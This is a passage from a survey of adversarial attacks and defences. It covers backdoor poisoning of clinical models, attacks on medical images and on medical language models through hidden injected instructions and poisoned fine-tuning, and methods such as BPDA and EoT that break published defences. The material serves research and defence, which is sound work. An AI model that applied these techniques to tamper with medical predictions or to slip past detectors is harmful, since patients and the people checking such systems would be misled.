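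Poisoning 0.4 per cent of the training records made the trigger work 98 per cent of the time on a linear model. The earlier attack on values had to poison 3 per cent to do as well. On clean records, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by only 0.01 on average, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. The attacker could also restrict the backdoor to one group, such as patients over 80 kilograms.

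Joe and colleagues acknowledge that a model has difficulty learning the trigger if it never receives the mask. Dropping the mask would therefore weaken the attack, but the model would also lose useful information. To support their claim that inspectors would overlook the pattern, they compared it numerically with real masks but did not test it on any inspectors.

### Medical images

Scans and photographs are easier to attack than records, because attacks designed for ordinary images work on them unchanged. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.02, and with visible patches placed on the images. The surrogate for the transfer attacks was a separately trained network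 with the same architecture.

| Accuracy | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

These results are dated, but the comparison between patches is still useful. Covering part of the picture with a real image of the other class did some harm, but far less than the adversarial patch, so covering part of the picture cannot alone explain the adversarial patch's effect.

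A more recent audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026), used a weaker attack on DenseNet121, a common architecture for chest X-rays. It tested the model on 150 images showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy lungs. One step along the gradient with a budget of 0.021 reduced accuracy from 89.3 to 62.0 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 54 to 70. Accuracy was 64.0 per cent with double the budget, which suggests that the attack was far from the worst case. PGD would very likely have lowered accuracy much further.

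Gabriel and Yusuf also argue that scanner differences and image compression cause changes of similar size, so clinics may already be seeing such failures. Their experiment doesn't support this, since it tested only changes computed from the gradient, not accidental ones.

They also tried simple defences. Taking a majority vote over five shifted or flipped copies raised accuracy under attack from 61.3 to 72.7 per cent, while blurring the images lowered it to 34.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. The blur itself may have caused the drop, but this can't be checked because they report no result for blurred clean images. They also ran a brief round of adversarial training but report no accuracy for it.

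### Language models given patient notes

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave language models summaries of MIMIC-III discharge notes and asked for advice on vaccination, drugs and tests. In one attack, a third party that runs the medical service adds malicious instructions that the user can't see. In the other, the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers and then distributes it. Neither attack alters the patient's notes. The table gives results on about 200 notes for GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

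| Share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended | No attack | Hidden instructions | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| An MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |

The hidden instructions told the model what to conclude, so the middle column mostly measures how well the model follows instructions, not how easily it misjudges a patient's notes. The poisoned models are more worrying because they scored about as well as cleanly trained ones on standard medical exam questions, so a hospital that relied on such tests would not notice the tampering.

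### Who would gain from an attack

The lasting contribution of Finlayson and colleagues was their argument that healthcare providers have financial reasons to attack medical models. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. In the United States, diagnosis codes often determine how much an insurer pays, and some providers already practise "upcoding", or choosing the codes that bring the highest payment. Insurers require test results as proof before they pay for some treatments, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation as well. A dermatologist paid per operation could then perturb skin images so that the algorithm approves every operation.

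Insurers and drug companies, like doctors, have a motive to tamper with images. An insurer could perturb images of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could perturb the scans that show whether a tumour has shrunk. Tampering is hard to prove because specialists often disagree about borderline images. Hospitals also replace software slowly. In 2013, most still used a diagnosis coding system published in 1978. These attacks were all scenarios about future systems, and Finlayson and colleagues presented no case of one.

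Anyone who can edit a record or an image can lie without attacking the model. The dermatologist, for example, could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues respond that medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substitution by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones or by searching for it among past submissions. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it does show the patient. This is a good answer where insurers run such checks, but where they don't, substitution is easier and needs no knowledge of the model.

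The objection is stronger for coded records. Someone who replaces "chronic airway obstruction" with "chronic bronchitis" has already entered a false diagnosis, and the attack only helps them choose which one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a subtler version, in which a provider selects accurate codes that together bring an unusually high payment. That would be a genuine adversarial example, since the record stays accurate. But MedAttacker and SurvAttack require only that a new code resemble the old one, not that it be true of the patient. It is also less clear who would profit from changing a mortality prediction than from changing a bill.

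### Defences tried on records

Wang, Tang and colleagues describe *RADAR* as the first defence for health records collected over time. It adapts MagNet, an image defence based on an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on clean records should reconstruct clean records well and altered ones badly. RADAR raises an alarm if any of three numbers exceeds a threshold: the difference between the record and its reconstruction, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two, or the classifier's uncertainty about the reconstruction. The classifier then uses the reconstruction in place of the suspect record.

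On a MIMIC-III mortality model, RADAR filtered out more than 90 per cent of adversarial records. Wang and colleagues tested it against an attack much like that of Sun and colleagues and against a version of their own, meant to be harder to detect. Their version adds a reward for a high value of N(x | x′, I), the Gaussian probability density of the original record x when the altered record x′ is the mean. Since

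N(x | x′, I) ∝ exp(−½‖x − x′‖₂²),

this reward depends only on the distance between the two records. It is another penalty on large changes, and nothing in the attack's loss refers to the autoencoder or the three alarms. The 90 per cent therefore says little about an attacker who knows about RADAR and optimises against it. Other researchers have since shown that attacks on a model's explanations, as opposed to its predictions, can get past detectors that catch conventional adversarial examples.

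Two other teams attacked their own defences directly. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, worked on heart recordings. Ordinary PGD leaves square-edged steps that no heart produces, so they also used an attack restricted to smooth changes. Their defence is an ensemble whose members learn different features or receive different frequency bands, and they attacked all the members at once. They aimed partly to make the ensemble uncertain when it is wrong, so that a clinician can check the case. On single-channel recordings, training the members to use different features improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. Splitting the frequencies did not improve accuracy but made the uncertainty estimates more useful. Adversarial training helped on both datasets but considerably lowered accuracy on unattacked 12-channel recordings.

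As a defence, Yang and colleagues reworded the prompts sent to the language models they had attacked. For GPT-4o, this lowered the success rate of poisoned training by about 43 percentage points on average. When the attacker included reworded prompts in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3 70B. In all three cases, the developers of the defence ran the tests themselves.

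## Defences that hide the gradient, and how attackers recover it

A defence can stop PGD by correcting the model's errors near each input, or by leaving the errors in place and making the gradient useless for finding them. The second is called gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). An attacker who can repair or bypass the gradient will still find adversarial examples.

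### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It adds a number T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

probability of label i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender then works in four steps:

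1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60 per cent for "7" and 40 per cent for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother function, whose output changes less when the image changes. They tested distillation against an attack that could alter up to 112 input values to obtain a chosen wrong label. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by at most 1.37 percentage points, and gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰.

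The gradients shrank because the output had saturated, not because the function had become smooth. Training divides the logits Z by T before the softmax, so the network learns logits about T times larger than usual. For example, if a network with two labels gives the right one 99 per cent at T = 100, the gap between the logits is about 4.6 after dividing by T and about 460 before. At T = 1, a gap of 460 makes the gradient vanish, as in the earlier example of saturation.

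Dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing the network's answers, because the largest logit stays the largest. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this, made two other small changes to the attack, and obtained the label they wanted for 96.4 per cent of digits by altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison is not quite fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation protected anything. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

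An attacker can also avoid the masked gradient by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and transferring it to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used this method to evade defensive distillation. It also fooled a network trained on adversarial examples up to 71.25 per cent of the time when the training budget was 0.15, but the attack stopped working when the budget was 0.3. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the attacker's search but does not correct the model's wrong predictions. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

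### Steps without a usable slope, and BPDA

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts the causes of gradient masking into three types and gives a way to overcome each. It calls gradients "obfuscated" when the defence's own design causes the masking.

The simplest cause is a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, and the model is right when

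s = 2.1 − 3z₁ − z₂

is above zero, where z₁ and z₂ are the rounded pixels. An image with pixels 0.52 and 0.54 rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.1. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded values as they were, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the rounding when it computes the model's output and ignores it when it computes the gradient. If g is the preprocessing step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats the derivative of g as 1:

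∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

In the example, this gives slopes of −3 and −1, so the attacker raises both pixels. With a budget of 8/255, they become 0.551 and 0.571, which round to (0.6, 0.6), and the score drops to −0.3. Rounding turned a change of 0.031 into one of 0.1, so here it helped the attacker.

The general version of BPDA works for any layer that blocks the gradient. The attacker finds a smooth function that behaves much like the layer and uses it only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than PGD does on an undefended model. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well worked far worse, and failed completely against one defence.

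### Random steps, and expectation over transformation

A defence may also resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network. A gradient computed for one random draw can be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which attackers also use to make printed patches, maximises the average loss over the draws:

maximise E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where t is a random transformation from the set T that the defence uses. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws k transformations at each step and computes

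(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x + δ), y).

The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37 per cent of the time, an average of 10 draws about 15 per cent, and an average of 100 less than 0.1 per cent.

Averaging removes random variation but not a consistent error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this in a defence that consistently shifts the direction an attacker infers from the model's scores. The defence kept its performance under EoT and under PendulumAttack, which is designed to learn and exploit a defence's pattern. But this is a much narrower threat model, in which the attacker can only send queries. The defence probably does little against transfer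 attacks, which don't use the target's scores.

### Long chains of computation

Some defences clean the image with an optimisation loop or a network that they run many times. The gradient through such a loop is the product of the slopes of its steps, so it can become too small or too large to give PGD a usable direction. Over 100 steps, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each slope is 0.5 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each is 1.5.

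BPDA can often skip the loop. The other remedy, reparameterisation, searches only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z,

and then follows the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z. The loop g no longer appears in the calculation.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model specified in each paper. The L∞ budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) except where the table lists another value.

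| Defence | Test data | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10 | their adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested with a single gradient step only | 0% |
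| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 budget | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, budget 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. The jumps from 0 to 1 have no slope, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace each jump with a ramp on the backward pass. The developers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. The BPDA attack cut this to 30 per cent, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

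The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues used EoT against the random transformations, BPDA against those with no derivative, and both methods together against those that were random and had no derivative. They broke activation pruning by averaging ten gradients at each step. The developers of random resizing had considered an attack that averages over many more resizing patterns, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out with EoT, and every targeted attack succeeded, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

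LID measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its developers did not intend it as a defence, but they found that it distinguished adversarial images well and that an attack which also tried to lower LID failed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the LID detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97 per cent of them as benign, compared with 98 per cent of unaltered images.

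PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean the image with a generative model before classification, as diffusion purifiers do now. Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input among those its generator G can produce. Athalye and colleagues used the reparameterisation x = G(z) to find adversarial examples among the generator's own images. These needed only 1.46 times as much distortion as on an undefended network. A perfect search would have left them unchanged, but the real one moved them far enough to spoil the attack, so the team then used BPDA, which succeeded only 45 per cent of the time. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy therefore came from errors in its own search, and 55 per cent is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

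The two defences that relied on adversarial training did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below the level claimed. These claims were also more modest than most of the others.

They list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
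- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails for some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

None of these signs can appear if the white-box attack is working properly, because that attacker has more information or more freedom. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the black-box sign before anyone broke it. Transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent. VideoPure, the video defence described earlier, shows the same sign. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

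### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Six years later, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that passed the standard test and also seemed to have meaningful gradients. The aim was to make a network's vision more like human vision, without adversarial training. The defence has three parts.

The network first receives each picture at several resolutions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the defence makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, scales them back to 32 and stacks them. It also adds random noise to every copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye.

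The defence then makes a prediction from every layer of the network, not just the last, using a small linear classifier for each. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the last layer of an ordinary network, most of the earlier layers still classified the object correctly, but accuracy fell to zero at whichever layer they attacked directly. No layer is robust by itself, so the defence depends on it being hard to fool enough layers with the same perturbation.

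CrossMax, the third part, combines the predictions. An average is easy to manipulate because one very confident layer can dominate it. CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all of that classifier's logits. Then, for each label, it subtracts the highest of the resulting values across classifiers. Finally, it takes the median for each label, or the third-highest value when the classifiers are layers of one network. The table shows an example with three classifiers and an image of a dog, after an attacker has fooled the third classifier.

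| Classifier | Dog, logit | Car, logit | Dog, after subtraction | Car, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | −28 | 0 |
| Combined | 3 (mean) | 10.7 (mean) | 0 (median) | −2 (median) |

Averaging gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog". (The second subtraction changes nothing here, because the highest value for each label is already zero.) But the median also hides information from the attacker. A small change to the logits of classifier 1 or 3 does not affect the combined result, so the gradient contains no information about either. As the attack proceeds, a different classifier can become the median, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this and describe it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker.

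They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, using perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a network with the multi-resolution input alone kept 41.4 per cent accuracy. Adding the predictions of its layers raised this to 53.1, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.9, close to the 73.7 of the best adversarially trained model at the time. These tests used 128 images, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71.9 figure runs from about 64 to 79. On CIFAR-100, the defence scored 48.2 per cent, compared with 42.7 for the previous best model.

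The gradients were perhaps more persuasive than the scores. Perturbations computed against this defence looked like the target class, whereas those computed against an ordinary network look like static. If an attacker has to draw something like a car before the model classifies the image as one, the model seems to rely on the same features as people, and a faint perturbation should not be enough to fool it. Masked gradients, by contrast, might be expected to look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically look meaningful will also be robust.

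The multi-resolution input may explain much of the readability. The researchers themselves found that any perturbation built as a sum of patterns at several resolutions tends to look meaningful, and they used this to generate recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers, which are not robust.

Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested the defence again in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They attributed the gradient masking to the defence's randomness and the way it combines its predictions, and got around both with standard adaptive techniques. In their corrected results for CIFAR-10, the model scored 88.9 per cent on clean images and 61.8 per cent under AutoAttack. As they added steps to their own attack, accuracy fell to 54.0, 32.6, 27.5 and finally about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent a classifier would score by giving every image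 the same answer.

Their first version had reported accuracy near zero, which was wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he tried to reproduce the result with his own code, failed, and then found the mistake in theirs. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, it correctly kept the perturbation to 8/255, but it measured this from the image that the previous round had produced, not from the original. After n rounds the total could reach

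‖xₙ − x‖∞ ≤ n · 8/255,

or 160/255 after 20. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after the second round and 30.5/255 after the fourth. Changes of that size are plain to see. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The remedy is to project every round back to within 8/255 of the original image, and the figure of about 11 per cent comes from the corrected attack.

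Fort argues that the defence keeps more robustness than this. He says that the critics attacked a quick demonstration version, and that a stronger model using all 54 layers kept over 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 under properly limited adaptive attacks. He calls this figure preliminary, and it is only an upper bound. The bug made the defence look worse than it was, but even Fort's figure is far below the 46.3 per cent that the first paper gave for such a model under AutoAttack.

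He also questions whether every successful attack should count. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. The audience mostly agreed with the model, seeing a road in a picture that was originally of a house and a mountain in one that was originally of the sea. If a perturbation within the budget changes what people see, the usual definition wrongly counts the model's answer as an error. But two selected pictures are too few to tell how often this happens, and a short list of labels makes agreement more likely.

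### SABRE

SABRE filters an input to remove noise before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it for 2024. Its developers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent against the strongest earlier defence.

Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of SABRE's published results could not be right. The SABRE paper reported about 93 per cent accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. On speech commands, accuracy rose from 83.6 per cent without an attack to 95.7 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. The SABRE paper also compared SABRE with ME-Net, a similar defence that a 2020 study of thirteen defences had already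 broken, but did not test SABRE against the attack used in that study.

The cause was BPDA itself. SABRE's filter had a usable gradient, but the test code replaced it with the derivative of the identity function. After Carlini changed the one line that did this, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0 per cent. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it fell below 5 per cent, and to 0 when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 7.

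The developers accepted that this attack worked and released three revised versions of the code in turn. Carlini broke each one.

| Version of the code | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | Rounding with a slope of the wrong sign | Added BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
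| Second revision, late May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with no slope | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Third revision, 4 June 2024 | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

The rounding in the first revision was supposed to be differentiable. Between jumps, the function returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input, so its slope was slightly negative almost everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this slope made it step away from the adversarial examples. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for this test himself because the developers had not yet released theirs.

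On MNIST, the first revision kept some robustness, and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. The revision rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. Most pixels in these images are already nearly black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across 0.5, and the rounding removes the perturbation. But a 2017 paper had reported an attack success rate of 13 per cent for such rounding alone, so SABRE's filter seemed to add nothing. When Carlini rounded to the nearest tenth instead, the attack succeeded every time.

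The third revision of the code removed all the rounding, although the developers had earlier told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. In this revision the gradient pointed the wrong way, and Carlini could not say why. Unmodified PGD raised the model's accuracy to 100 per cent, whereas the paper had reported 93, so he concludes that this version cannot be the code behind the published results.

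In a reply written before the revisions, which Carlini prints in full, SABRE's developers say that it also removes noise from clean inputs. They say attacked inputs can score higher because the filter acts more strongly when there is more noise. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and they considered attacks that use no gradient outside their threat model. Carlini answers that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, so a white-box threat model already includes those attacks.

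## Defences that detect or clean attacked inputs

SABRE belongs to a large group of defences that act on an input before the classifier labels it. A purifier, such as SABRE's filter, changes the input to try to remove the perturbation. A detector leaves the input unchanged but rejects it if it looks suspicious. Both can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. But most detectors and purifiers are themselves models that an attacker can include in the attack.

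### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Suppose a detector gives each image a score Z_D, which is above zero when it judges the image to be adversarial. The attacker then needs an image that gets the wrong label from the classifier and a negative score from the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, merge the two models into one classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". If the original classifier has N labels with logits Z_F, the merged classifier has the logits

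G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

As long as the highest original logit is positive, the extra label has the highest logit exactly when the detector score Z_D is above zero. Take an image with a logit of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and a detector score of 0.4. The extra label's logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, so the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". An attacker who wants "cat" could look for a nearby image with logits of 4 for "dog" and 6 for "cat" and a detector score of −0.5. The extra label's logit is then only 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the classifier outputs "cat". The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can search for such an image because G is an ordinary list of logits.

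### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, so has to attack a substitute and transfer the result.

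All the attacks were designed to produce a chosen wrong label. They had no fixed limit on perturbation size, so robustness is measured by the average L2 size of the perturbation they needed. The table covers six of the ten defences.

| What the defence does | Zero-knowledge attacks stopped | L2 size needed with perfect knowledge, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | 98.5% (MNIST) | 2.26, up from 2.05 (MNIST) |
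| Trains a separate network on the images | 98% (MNIST) | 2.31, up from 2.05 (MNIST) |
| Trains a network on the classifier's hidden layers | 81%, with 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.227, up from 0.169 (CIFAR-10) |
| Compares the last hidden layer with that of training images | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 3.81, up from 2.05 (MNIST) |
| Switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answers agree | 75% (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 3.68, up from 2.05 (MNIST); 1.1, about five times as large (CIFAR-10) |
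| Blurs the image | 80% (MNIST) | no increase |

Two of the other four failed even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One applied a statistical test to whole sets of images and could not tell 100 attacked digits from 100 natural ones. The other caught 62 per cent of attacked digits in its first stage, but also wrongly flagged 37 per cent of natural ones.

The remaining two defences relied on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training data. One looked for unusual amounts of the last patterns, and it worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the way the dataset was made. The border of an MNIST image is almost always black, the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, and the attacks had left faint grey marks there. CIFAR-10 images showed no such difference, and an attacker could evade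 the defence on MNIST by leaving those patterns unchanged. The other defence gave the classifier only the first patterns, which made it easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network.

The random-network detector was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first combined loss failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the attacked images. The detector's score depended on probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked, which is also a problem with cross-entropy. They then averaged the Carlini-Wagner loss over several random versions of the network, and 98 per cent of the attacks succeeded, with perturbations that were still invisible on CIFAR-10. A tester who had stopped after the first loss would have reported that the detector was fairly strong.

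Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. A limited-knowledge attacker with a separate half of the MNIST training data evaded the extra-label detector 98 per cent of the time. The perturbations were only 4 per cent larger than those needed to transfer an attack to an undefended network.

These networks and datasets are small by current standards, but the same gap in testing remains for newer detectors, such as VLAD and RADAR.

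### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, the best-known purifier. It uses a diffusion model trained on clean images and works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the input x, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
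2. Remove the noise gradually. At each small step, the diffusion model estimates which direction leads back towards natural images, and the purifier moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but too much erases the object. On CIFAR-10, with the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. But random changes mostly cancel, as in the earlier linear model. In such a model with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, the perturbation would still shift the score about ten times as far as the noise typically does. The defence therefore relies heavily on the denoising step.

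Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but their proof doesn't show that the two are close after the small amount of noise DiffPure adds.

DiffPure was tested with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it kept 70.64 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.24 per cent for the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, it kept 40.93 to 44.39 per cent, depending on the classifier. Much of this accuracy depended on the fresh noise in step 2. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack fell to 39.86 per cent.

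### Why the gradient is hard to compute

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole process, including every denoising step. Each step runs a deep network, so the full calculation passes through thousands of layers. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. The noise also differs between runs, so the attacker has to average gradients over many slow runs (the EoT method described earlier).

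Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The gradient is exact in theory, but the solver makes small numerical errors at each step, so the attack follows a slightly wrong gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead let the attacker remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits into memory. This gives the gradient of a slightly different purifier, but attacks worked much better with it. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD with averaging reduced accuracy to 74.38 per cent with the adjoint method and to 46.84 per cent with the shortened process. BPDA, which many developers of purifiers had considered the strongest attack, left accuracy at 81.45 per cent. AutoAttack,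 the standard test, was also too weak here, leaving accuracy at 63.60 per cent even with the better gradients.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) kept all the steps. It uses far less memory by storing only the image after each step, then working backwards and recomputing one step at a time. It also adds a second loss that pushes the partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same stage, which gives the attacker a signal that doesn't have to travel through the whole chain. On CIFAR-10 it left 46.88 per cent accuracy under the same budget, almost exactly Lee and Kim's figure. Square Attack left 82.81 per cent, so a black-box check would not have exposed the problem.

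### One purification or several

These tests purified each finished adversarial image once and checked the label. Because DiffPure is random, the same image can fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single check underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again.

Suppose purification is random and an attacked image still fools the classifier 20 per cent of the time. A single test will usually show the attack failing. If the attacker submits the image ten times, the chance of at least one success is 89 per cent. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's outputs, the attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

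In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured both cases and found errors in every earlier program that computed the gradient by recomputing steps. In some of these programs, rounding made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. The table compares the tests of DiffPure and gives a range where a test used several classifiers.

| Test | Counted as correct if | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 |
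|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one purification is right | 70.64% | 40.93–44.39% |
| Lee and Kim | one purification is right | 46.84% | – |
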